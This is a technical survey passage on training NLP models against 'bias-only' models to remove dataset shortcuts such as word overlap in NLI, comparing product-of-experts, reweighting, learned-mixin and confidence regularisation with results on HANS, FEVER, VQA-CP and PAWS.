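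When there are several suspect cues, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues build a separate bias-only model for each. They avoid training one classifier on all the features together because it could also learn relations between the cues.

### The HANS model on one sentence pair

Take a pair from McCoy and colleagues, with the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise does not entail the hypothesis. Clark and colleagues feed five features to a linear classifier, and for this pair they come out as follows:

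| Feature | Value for this pair |
|---|---|
| Is the hypothesis an unbroken stretch of the premise? | No |
| Do all words of the hypothesis appear in the premise? | Yes |
| Share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise | 100% |
| Average distance from each premise word to the nearest hypothesis word | Low, since only "was" and "by" lack an exact match |
| Largest of these distances | The distance for "was" or "by", whichever is greater |

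The distances are cosine distances between word vectors, which are small for words that people use in similar ways.

Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The judge was paid by the actor." This premise does entail the hypothesis, but it contains the same words, so all five features keep their values and the classifier has to give both pairs the same answer. That answer will probably be "entailment", because most MNLI pairs with complete overlap have that label.

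Clark and colleagues force the classifier to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it concentrates on telling entailment from non-entailment. If it gives entailment 80%, for example, the other two get 10% each. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction in HANS because the line between them was often unclear. For example, if "the judge helped the actor", the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but the sentence implies that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction".

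The equal split also keeps the overlap features out of a decision they have no business in. Write p for the main model's probabilities and b for those of the bias-only model. In a product of experts, the ratio of neutral to contradiction is

(p_neutral · b_neutral) / (p_contradiction · b_contradiction) = p_neutral / p_contradiction, whenever b_neutral = b_contradiction.

The choice between those two labels then rests entirely on the main model.

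MNLI's three labels are about equally frequent, so non-entailment makes up two thirds of the data, and a two-way classifier would favour it by two to one before using any features. Clark and colleagues therefore also weight the examples so that entailment and non-entailment count equally in total, which gives each entailment pair about twice the weight of a non-entailment pair.

This seems to have a side effect. A pair whose features carry no information should now get 50% for entailment and 25% for each of the other labels, instead of a third each. If a product of experts uses these probabilities unadjusted, the main model has to compensate. Where the correct probabilities are a third each, it would learn 20% for entailment and 40% for each of the others. This could partly explain why BERT's accuracy on entailed word-overlap examples in HANS fell from 96% to 54% with this method.

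### HYPO, CBOW and HAND

He and colleagues compared three bias-only models on the same task, so their study is the most direct test of how much the design matters. HYPO is a BERT model fine-tuned on the hypothesis alone. CBOW adds up the word vectors of each sentence and passes the two sums, their difference and their element-wise product to a one-layer network. HAND uses hand-made features for word overlap, negation and length, based on Naik and colleagues' error analysis.

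| | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| HYPO | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| CBOW | 81.2% | 66.1% |
| HAND | 76.7% | 65.4% |

CBOW's 81.2% is high for a model meant to rely only on shortcuts. Decomposable Attention, an ordinary NLI model that matches words across the two sentences, scored 85.3% on the same test. CBOW has evidently learned part of the real task, and main models trained against it lose accuracy on ordinary test sets.

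The next table gives F1 scores on the non-entailed examples of HANS for a BERT main model trained on MNLI against each of the three bias-only models. F1 here combines the share of non-entailed pairs the model finds with the share of its "non-entailment" predictions that are correct.

| BERT trained against | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
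| HYPO | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| CBOW | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| HAND | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

He et al. conclude that HAND works best because its features fit the word-overlap rule. On its own, HAND labels almost every HANS pair an entailment, so it captures the shortcut that HANS tests. It gives BERT an average F1 of 57.7 over the three columns, compared with about 48 for each of the others. But the paper's explanation that HYPO helps less because it captures no word overlap fits only two of the columns, since HYPO leads HAND by nine points in the word-overlap column.

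The lead could easily be chance. He et al. give one score per setting with no indication of the spread, which can be large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on one kind of word-overlap example, where subject and object swap places, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

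Their other results also count against HYPO. With Decomposable Attention as the main model, HAND raised the word-overlap score from 0.5 to 27.1, while HYPO raised it only to 1.7. With ESIM, a recurrent model, HAND scored highest in all three columns. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model, its HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below the 61.9% from ordinary training. Using their overlap features instead raised it to 66.3%.

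Still, a rise from 7.8 to 79.8 seems too large to be luck alone. HYPO may have had an indirect effect. A hypothesis-only model can't detect overlap, but length and wording might reveal many of the high-overlap hypotheses that workers made by deleting words from the premise. Training against such a model would then reduce the influence of some of those examples. That might be enough for BERT, which can represent word order, whereas Decomposable Attention has no access to word order.

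He and colleagues tested precision more cleanly by planting label names in front of SNLI hypotheses. They used HYPO to imitate a developer who suspects the hypothesis but can't say what is wrong with it. As the planted cue became more reliable, main models trained against HYPO lost at most about 5 points, while ordinary models lost about 20. For comparison, they considered a bias-only model that receives only the planted label, which in effect removes the examples where the cue gives the answer away. This model did better than HYPO, because HYPO also captured legitimate information in the hypothesis that the main model then failed to learn fully.

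A vague specification can provide much of the protection, as long as the bias-only model's input contains the cue. A precise specification discards less real evidence, but the developer has to know what the cue is. HYPO's lead in one column is too uncertain to show that precision doesn't matter.

### How large the model should be

Most early bias-only models were small because researchers assumed that shortcuts are simple. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this by comparing a simple classifier with five sizes of BERT, from "tiny" to "base", as the bias-only model. For each cue, they trained the bias-only model only on examples that have the cue, then trained a BERT-base main model combined with it in a product of experts.

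Each cue has its own challenge set, filtered from the existing in-distribution development or test data. The set contains examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label, such as non-entailed hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise. For the two FEVER cues, the sets contain examples that a claim-only or evidence-only model got wrong. The table compares results by the main model's accuracy on these examples, in percent.

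| Bias-only model | MNLI: all words in premise | MNLI: unbroken stretch | MNLI: negation in hypothesis | FEVER: claim only | FEVER: evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Simple classifier | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| BERT-mini | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| BERT-small | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
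| BERT-medium | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 | 89.8 | 93.9 |

Zhao and colleagues' main conclusion is that the best size differs from cue to cue. But they ran each setting only three times, and many of the differences are within the spread between runs, so the exact ranking of sizes is unreliable. For overlap and for both FEVER cues, any bias-only model was better than none.

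Size had its clearest effect in the negation column, where a BERT-base bias-only model lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 60.8%. A large BERT trained on sentence pairs that contain negation sees both sentences, so it can learn to do NLI on those pairs instead of relying only on the negation. Training then discourages the main model from learning the same thing. The claim-only model carries less of this risk because its input leaves out the evidence, which a larger model can't recover. It was also the only case where BERT-base gave the best result.

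Combining the best bias-only model for each cue gave 70.6% accuracy on HANS, compared with 67.1% for the usual logistic regression. However, these larger models reduced accuracy on MNLI's matched development set from 83.5% to 81.5%.

### What over-confidence does

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that an over-confident bias-only model can hurt in-distribution accuracy. The main model is trained against the bias-only model's probabilities, so a bias-only model that picks the right label can still do harm by giving that label too high a probability. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For instance, 80% of the examples to which it gives an 80% chance of entailment should be entailments.

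Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, work out the consequences. In a product of experts, the best possible main model satisfies

main(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / b(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the label's true probability given the whole input and b(y | x) is the bias-only model's probability. If b is correct, the division removes exactly the contribution of the cue and leaves the evidence from meaning (assuming that the labels are balanced and that cue and meaning are independent given the label). If b is too extreme, the division removes too much.

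Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common labels and that 70% of the pairs with high word overlap are entailments. Consider two such pairs. In one, the meaning alone would make entailment 67% likely; in the other, 40%. The formula gives the following probabilities of entailment for the main model:

| Bias-only model's probability of entailment | Pair where meaning gives 67% | Pair where meaning gives 40% |
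|---|---|---|
| 60% (under-confident) | 76% | 51% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 67% | 40% |
| 90% (over-confident) | 34% | 15% |

With the over-confident bias-only model, the main model rejects the first pair even though its meaning supports entailment, because it has learned to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. With the under-confident one, the main model still relies partly on the shortcut and narrowly classifies the second pair as entailment.

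Xiong and colleagues prove that once the calibration error passes a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the label that the meaning supports as the error grows. The threshold tends to be lower when the meaning leaves the label uncertain, as it often does in NLI. They also prove that the main model fails to choose the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model assigns that answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. In the first pair, entailment is 82% likely given the full input, so a bias-only probability of 90% for entailment reverses the main model's answer, but 70% does not.

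In the extreme case, the bias-only model gives an answer a probability of zero, and the main model can't outweigh this because the two models' probabilities are multiplied. Clark and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in visual question answering, so they added a learned amount to the bias-only model's probabilities to soften them.

Xiong and colleagues found that existing bias-only models were poorly calibrated. A classifier with hand-made overlap features was over-confident, as was a BERT model trained on just 2,000 examples to find shortcuts on its own, while a hypothesis-only model was under-confident. The researchers tried correcting this with temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration. Temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by one learned number, which changes its confidence but never its chosen label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation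 to the logarithms of the probabilities, so it can also change the label.

| Product of experts with | HANS | MNLI, with overlap features | FEVER Symmetric (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated bias-only model | 68.1% | 82.8% | 62.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 69.1% | 83.9% | 63.3% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 70.7% | 84.1% | 65.9% |

The gain on FEVER is fairly convincing. The gain on HANS is smaller than the standard deviation across the uncalibrated runs (3.4 points), although three of the four training methods showed a similar improvement. The exception was learned-mixin, which the theory does not cover. In this method, the main model sets how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. Its HANS accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration.

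Correcting the under-confident hypothesis-only model slightly lowered MNLI accuracy, as the theory predicts, and helped little or not at all on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Results on images, with a BagNet as the bias-only model, were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that calibration errors matter less for images because people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether a sentence is entailed.

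Part of the benefit on HANS may have come from correcting the balance between labels. Dirichlet calibration raised the overlap classifier's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. If those figures are for two-label classification, always answering "non-entailment" would score about 67%, which is better than the uncalibrated classifier. Giving entailment and non-entailment equal weight in training would produce that kind of error.

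### Checks that need no test data

A developer can check a bias-only model using only held-out data from the training distribution. The model should be more accurate than always guessing the most common label; otherwise, the cue does not help predict labels in that data. It should also be much less accurate than an ordinary model. On SNLI, CBOW is easily more accurate than guessing the most common label, but its accuracy is arguably too close to an ordinary model's.

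Confinement is easy to test directly by changing something the model is not supposed to use and checking its output, which should stay exactly the same. The overlap classifier of Clark and colleagues passes this test when the judge and the actor swap places. The version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues might not, because it includes similarities between BERT's representations of the words, and those representations depend on context.

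Checking calibration also requires only held-out examples. The developer groups them by predicted probability and compares each group's average with the actual share of the label. Training examples would give a misleading result, because the bias-only model may have memorised their labels, which would make its confidence look justified. Clark and colleagues mention the risk of overfitting but consider most bias-only models too simple for it to matter. That argument is weaker for a fine-tuned BERT such as HYPO. One remedy is to split the training data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. Xiong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation in a similar way to fit their Dirichlet calibrator.

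The in-distribution counterexamples of Zhao and colleagues can help a developer choose between designs. The bias-only model should do badly on them, and training against it should help the main model do better. But such counterexamples can be scarce. McCoy and colleagues found 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap rule in MNLI's training data, of which only 72 also contradict the version about unbroken stretches and only 58 the version about complete phrases. Some may also be labelling errors. And because the developer selects counterexamples by the suspected cue, they can't be used to find a cue missing from the list.

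After training, the developer can check whether the main model still does well and badly on the same examples as the bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the correlation between the two models' per-example losses and found it was lower after training against the bias-only model than after ordinary training. The method with the lower correlation was also more accurate on HANS and on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

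A cruder measure is how often the two models choose the same label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that this agreement fell from 49.9% to 45.0% on SNLI. The number is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect main model agrees with the bias-only model whenever the bias-only model is right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure is compatible with 45.0% agreement, given that the main model was right 89.1% of the time. A perfect model would then have agreed 45.8% of the time, so there was little excess agreement to remove. Counting agreement only on the examples that the bias-only model gets wrong is more informative, because every agreement there is an error by the main model.

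## How the bias-only model changes the training of the main model

A developer can use the bias-only model's probabilities to weight each example in the main model's training, or combine the two models' predictions and compute the loss on the combined prediction.

In the formulas below, y is the correct label, m_k is the main model's probability for label k, and b_k is the bias-only model's. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log m_y. The model first computes a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of label k is

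m_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and m_k if it is not.

Training moves the scores against the gradient, raising the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − m_y and lowering every other label's score in proportion to that label's probability.

### Giving easy examples less weight

The simplest method of Clark and colleagues is to multiply each example's loss by 1 − b_y, so that an example counts for less if the cue alone gives away its label. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raises this weight to a power γ:

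loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log m_y.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' method. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default. The gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the weight.

A third option, inverse reweighting, weights each example's loss by 1/b_y. Suppose that, for a given input, label k is correct with probability p_k and has weight w_k. The average loss is then lowest when m_k is proportional to w_k · p_k. With inverse weights, that product is p_k / b_k. The calibration analysis of Xiong and colleagues uses the same division to remove the cue's contribution.

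The other two weights only approximate this division. If the bias-only model gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, examples with the second label must weigh 18 times as much as examples with the first to cancel the cue. The weight 1 − b_y makes them 9.5 times as heavy, which leaves part of the shortcut in place. The focal loss with γ = 2 makes them 90 times as heavy, so the cue starts to count against its usual label.

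Inverse weighting, however, counts an example a thousand times if the bias-only model gives its correct label a probability of 0.001, and some such examples are probably labelling errors. In one of Xiong and colleagues' MNLI experiments, which used an over-confident bias-only model, in-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation over five runs of 4.8 points with inverse reweighting and 0.2 points with a product of experts.

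The crudest weighting drops every example that the bias-only model gets right. He et al. found that this can reverse the shortcut. In the remaining examples, the correct label is never the one the bias-only model prefers, so the main model learns to avoid that label. With HAND, a bias-only model built on word overlap, BERT's F1 score on HANS's word-overlap examples fell from 67.2 to 10.0 for entailed pairs and rose from 7.8 to 66.0 for non-entailed pairs. Its accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set fell from 90.8% to 46.3%.

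### Multiplying the predictions

A product of experts keeps every example at full weight but computes the loss on a combined prediction c:

c_k = m_k · b_k / (sum of m_j · b_j over all labels j), loss = −log c_y.

Clark and colleagues derive the product from the assumption that He and colleagues also make, that the cue is independent of the rest of the input given the label. Write "cue" for the suspect features and "rest" for the remaining information. Bayes' rule gives

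p(y | cue, rest) ∝ p(y | rest) · p(cue | y, rest).

By the independence assumption, the last factor is just p(cue | y). Applying Bayes' rule again turns it into p(y | cue) / p(y), up to a constant, so

p(y | cue, rest) ∝ p(y | rest) · p(y | cue) / p(y).

The developer wants a model of p(y | rest) but usually can't train one directly, because the cue can't be removed from the input. The bias-only model supplies p(y | cue), so the main model has to supply p(y | rest) for the product of the two to match the labels. Clark and colleagues leave out p(y) because the labels in MNLI are about equally common and because, in visual question answering, they want to remove the preference for common answers anyway.

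The gradient has the same form as before, but with the combined prediction c in place of the main model's prediction m. It is c_k − 1 for the correct label and c_k for the others. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, c equals m and the example trains the main model as usual. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, c_y is 1 and the gradient is zero.

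He and colleagues reached the same loss by another route, which they call DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". They add the raw scores of the two models and train the main model to correct what the bias-only model gets wrong. Adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities and renormalising. Their analysis splits the loss into three terms:

−log c_y = −log m_y − log b_y + log(sum of m_k · b_k over all labels k).

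The first term is the ordinary loss. The second doesn't depend on the main model. The third grows when both models give high probability to the same labels, so minimising it pushes the main model's predictions away from the bias-only model's. Training is slower as a result. He et al. trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four, and their smaller models for 80 instead of 30.

In both of these studies, the bias-only model is trained first and then stays fixed while the main model trains. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the two together, which saves a step, but they stop the bias-only model's own loss from changing any part it shares with the main model, because the shared part would otherwise learn the shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* points out that the extra model adds computation to training either way.

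### One example under each loss

Suppose the bias-only model again gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while the main model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each label gives 0.54, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.56. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities 0.964 for the first label and 0.018 for each of the others.

The table shows the loss on this example, and in brackets how strongly training pushes up the correct label's score.

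| Loss | First label is correct | Second label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.511 (0.40) | 1.61 (0.80) |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 0.051 (0.04) | 1.53 (0.76) |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.005 (0.004) | 1.45 (0.72) |
| Inverse reweighting | 0.568 (0.44) | 32.2 (16) |
| Product of experts | 0.036 (0.036) | 4.03 (0.98) |

The focal weights behind the third row are 0.01 and 0.90. In the product of experts, the loss falls from 0.511 to 0.036 if the cue is right and rises from 1.61 to 4.03 if it is wrong. Examples that contradict the cue also influence training more than usual. *UNMASK*, which still lists the method among the main families of remedies in 2026, describes only the other effect, which is that examples the bias-only model predicts confidently get less weight.

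Together, the two effects remove the shortcut. Suppose a large group of examples all have this cue, their meaning gives no hint of the label, and the first label is correct for 90% of them. Ordinary training compares the main model's probability of 0.6 with the true 0.9 and raises the model's score for that label. The product of experts compares the combined probability of 0.964 with 0.9 and lowers the score. The score stops falling when the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, because the product then equals the bias-only model's 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which is already correct.

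### When the cue and the meaning are not independent

Clark and colleagues tested the losses on three versions of MNLI with artificial cues. At test time the cues are random, so they don't help a model predict the label.

In the "Indicator" version, a token in front of the hypothesis indicates the correct label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", the token indicates the correct label 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels. In "Dependent", a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicates whether the first is reliable. For 80% of examples, the end token is "0" and the front token is right with 90% probability. For the other 20%, the end token is "1" and the front token is random. The bias-only model receives only the front token in all three versions.

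| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training with random cues | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting fails on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability b_y of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights, 1 − b_y, hardly differ. The label that the token rules out has a probability of about 3%, and each of the other two has about 48.5%. To cancel the cue, an example with the ruled-out label should weigh about 16 times as much as one with another label, but 1 − b_y makes it weigh less than twice as much.

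The product of experts fails on Dependent because the independence assumption is false there. The bias-only model's input excludes the end token, so it always gives the label named by the front token a probability of about 79%, the average over reliable and unreliable cases. The main model's input includes the end token. When that token is "1", the front token is uninformative, and the main model can improve the product only by offsetting the 79%, so it learns to give that label a low probability. If the sentences gave no other evidence, the formula p_k / b_k would put this probability at about 6%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5%, since the sentences usually do give other evidence. The bias-only model is not used at test time, so the main model's probability for that label stays too low.

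By the same formula, the main model should give the named label a probability of about 55% when the end token is "0" and the sentences give no other evidence. So the model still follows the cue when the end token marks the cue as reliable, and goes against it otherwise.

Real data can have the same structure. In visual question answering, the bias-only model receives only the question type, while the main model receives the whole question. For the type "Is this a", the usual answer is "no". But neither "yes" nor "no" makes sense for "Is this a photo or painting?", and only the main model can detect this.

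### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

In learned-mixin, also by Clark and colleagues, the weight that the main model gives the bias-only model is an exponent t(x):

c_k ∝ m_k · b_k^t(x), with t(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

h is the main model's last hidden layer, and w is a vector learned along with the model's other parameters. The formula keeps t(x) positive, so the main model can't use it to reverse the cue. When t(x) = 1, this is the plain product of experts, and when t(x) = 0, the bias-only model has no effect.

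The gradient for the main model's scores is again c_k − 1 for the correct class and c_k for the others. Training also adjusts the exponent t(x), raising it when log b_y is higher than the average of log b_k weighted by the combined prediction. This roughly means that the combined prediction should give the cue more weight.

On Dependent, the exponent t(x) was almost exactly zero when the end token was "1" and about 1.9 otherwise. The main model no longer had anything to cancel, and it assigned an average probability of 34.5% to the label named by an unreliable front token, close to the unbiased 33%. The exponent also took sensible values on real questions, with 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual "no" was correct, and 0.00 for the question about the photo or painting.

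With this extra freedom, the training loss no longer determines a single main model. For any value of t(x), the product fits the training data perfectly if m_k is proportional to p_k / b_k^t(x). If t(x) is zero, this main model is just the ordinary model with the shortcut in it. The theory of Xiong and colleagues does not cover learned-mixin because the training loss cannot distinguish between these solutions.

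This is a problem in practice too. In reading comprehension, the exponent shrank to an average of 0.13 on Adversarial SQuAD with the filtered bias-only model, and learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · H(q), where q_k ∝ b_k^t(x) and H(q) = −(sum of q_k · log q_k).

H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. When the exponent t(x) is zero, q is uniform, so the penalty pushes t(x) up. On Adversarial SQuAD, the average t(x) rose from 0.13 to 5.16.

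An exponent of 5 in effect makes the bias-only model far more confident, which has the effects of over-confidence described earlier. With the plain TF-IDF model, the penalty raised F1 on the main version of Adversarial SQuAD from 42.0 to 48.3 but lowered it on the ordinary development set from 80.5 to 74.1. The best λ ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across tasks, and Clark and colleagues chose it using the test sets.

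### RUBi

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) introduced a related loss for visual question answering. A question-only model produces a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's raw scores by this mask before computing the loss. In the paper's example, most bananas in the training data are yellow. When the question asks for a banana's colour, the mask lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 if it is green.

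The effect is in the same direction as in a product of experts, but multiplying raw scores has no comparable derivation. If a raw score is negative, a larger mask value lowers that answer's probability instead of raising it. This might be why the method helped little on text, where Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by about one point on FEVER Symmetric and did not improve it on HANS.

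### Results on single shortcuts

The table gives the main results from 2019 and 2020. "SNLI hard" contains the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. InferSent is an older recurrent model that encodes each sentence separately. Each arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with training against a bias-only model.

| Challenge set | Loss | Source | Challenge accuracy | In-distribution accuracy |
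|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | 39.2% → 48.7% | Not given |
| VQA-CP v2 | RUBi | Cadene and colleagues | 38.5% → 47.1% | 63.1% → 61.2% |
| FEVER Symmetric | Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.5% → 66.3% | 86.0% → 86.5% |
| HANS | Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9% → 69.3% | 84.5% → 84.0% |
| SNLI hard, BERT | Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 80.5% → 83.0% | 90.5% → 89.6% |
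| SNLI hard, InferSent | Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 68.9% → 73.7% | 84.2% → 80.4% |
| SNLI hard, InferSent | Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 68.9% → 73.1% | 84.2% → 73.5% |

No single loss is best on every dataset. On VQA-CP, the plain product of experts reached only 39.9% and reweighting 40.1%, so almost all of the gain came from letting the exponent vary. The entropy penalty raised accuracy further, to 52.1%, with λ chosen on the test set. On HANS, the order was nearly reversed. Clark and colleagues' simple reweighting scored 69.2%, the product of experts 67.9% and learned-mixin 64.0%. The theory doesn't predict this, since only the product removes the cue exactly. However, Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs on HANS and suspect that the more complex losses add to the instability.

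The gain on FEVER is probably smaller than the 9.8 points Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report. They don't give the spread between runs. Using the same kind of claim-only model and five runs each, Xiong and colleagues improved from 56.5% to 62.0%, and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, improved from 57.9% to 61.7%. Both also lost about three points in-distribution, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues lost none. Joint training might explain part of the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect.

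The four groups' results agree more closely on HANS. The product of experts gained 4 to 8 points on HANS and lost 0.3 to 1.6 points on MNLI.

RUBi's gain on VQA-CP came mainly from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%. Accuracy on questions with other, non-numerical answers stayed at 43.2%. For questions of the form "Is this person skiing?", the answer is usually "yes" in the training set and "no" in the test set, and the model trained with RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. A model that had only learned to avoid the most common training answer would also score well on these questions, so the score is weak evidence that the model uses the image more.

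### Why in-distribution accuracy falls

These training methods unavoidably give up a useful cue, and they can also waste data. An example that can be solved with the cue may also contain plenty of real evidence, but if the main model receives almost no gradient from that example, it learns little about the cue or the evidence. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that forces the main model to solve such examples in another way, and they suspect this would require controlling how the model arrives at each answer.

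Training with a bias-only model lowers accuracy more when the main model is weaker. With the focal loss, InferSent lost 10.7 points on SNLI, while BERT lost only one. InferSent then scored almost the same on the ordinary and hard test sets (73.5% and 73.1%), mostly because it had become worse on the easy examples. It scored higher on both sets with the product of experts.

Utama and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to do well on HANS lost accuracy on MNLI largely on examples that the bias-only model solves. When they multiplied the main model's predictions by the bias-only model's at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to normal, but HANS accuracy fell back to its original level. This fits the theory, in which the product, rather than the main model, matches the training distribution. The result doesn't show how much real evidence the main model missed, because the bias-only model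 supplies the right answer on those examples whatever the reason for the main model's errors.

To avoid wasting examples, Utama and colleagues propose confidence regularisation. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record its probabilities t_k for each training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to how well the cue predicts the correct label:

target_k ∝ t_k^(1 − b_y).

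The main model learns to reproduce the flattened targets, and the gradient for each score is m_k − target_k. If b_y is close to 0, the target is nearly the same as the teacher's prediction. If b_y is close to 1, the target gives all labels nearly equal probability. For example, if the teacher gives the correct label 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and b_y = 0.9, the target for the correct label is 0.36. The example still trains the main model, but towards an uncertain answer.

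This gave 69.1% accuracy on HANS, almost the same as the 69.2% from the product of experts in the same study, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. However, part of the gain was unrelated to the cue, since training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities already raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%.

The method also had less effect where the shortcut was stronger. Utama and colleagues trained models on Quora Question Pairs to recognise duplicate questions, then tested them on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but mostly have different meanings.

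| Training | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | Quora, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 80.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% | 85.0% |

The product of experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates by 40 points but lowered it on duplicates by 26. The average of the two rose from 53% to 60%, so much of the change came from the main model answering "not a duplicate" more often. Confidence regularisation raised the average only to 55%. The bias-only model, which uses word overlap, gives the right answer a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. Over half of the targets in confidence regularisation therefore give the two answers nearly equal probability, and the main model learns very little from them.

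### When the cue is always right

All these losses depend on examples in which the cue is wrong or uninformative. In He et al.'s test with planted label names, a rate of 90% leaves only about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs with a randomly chosen name. Even in their best case, where the main model in effect trains on just these pairs, accuracy drops somewhat because there is less data.

That best case is optimistic because it assumes a bias-only model whose predictions are certain for the pairs with a deliberately correct name and uniform for the rest. A model given only the name can't distinguish the two groups, since a random name is also correct a third of the time, so it would give both the same probability.

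When the cue matches the label in 100% of training examples, the bias-only model gives every correct label a probability of 1. In a product of experts, c_y is then 1 on every example, so the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing. The focal loss multiplies every example's loss by zero, with the same result. Inverse reweighting gives every example a weight of 1, which is ordinary training, so the main model learns the cue. In the formula p_k / b_k, the wrong labels become zero divided by zero, so the formula no longer defines a target for the main model.

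A developer could still recover the evidence in the sentences by deleting the planted names, but a real cue such as "not" is harder to delete. He et al. conclude that more data or edited examples are needed.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, take the first of these routes. A typical shortcut in their field is the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of patients with the condition were taken after a drain was inserted, so a model can detect the drain instead of the disease. Boland and colleagues assume that someone can assemble a small set of images without the shortcut. They train a teacher model on that set and use it to guide a student model as it trains on the large set that contains the shortcut.

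The guidance covers the student's intermediate layers as well as its output. Boland and colleagues attach a small linear classifier, or probe, to each of several layers in both networks, and train it to predict the disease from what that layer computes. The student's loss is

cross-entropy on the labels + sum over layers of KL(student's probe, teacher's probe),

with a further term of the same kind for the final output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. The teacher has had no opportunity to connect the shortcut with the disease, so its predictions on the contaminated images should depend mostly on the anatomy. They give the student a training signal even on images where the shortcut reveals the label.

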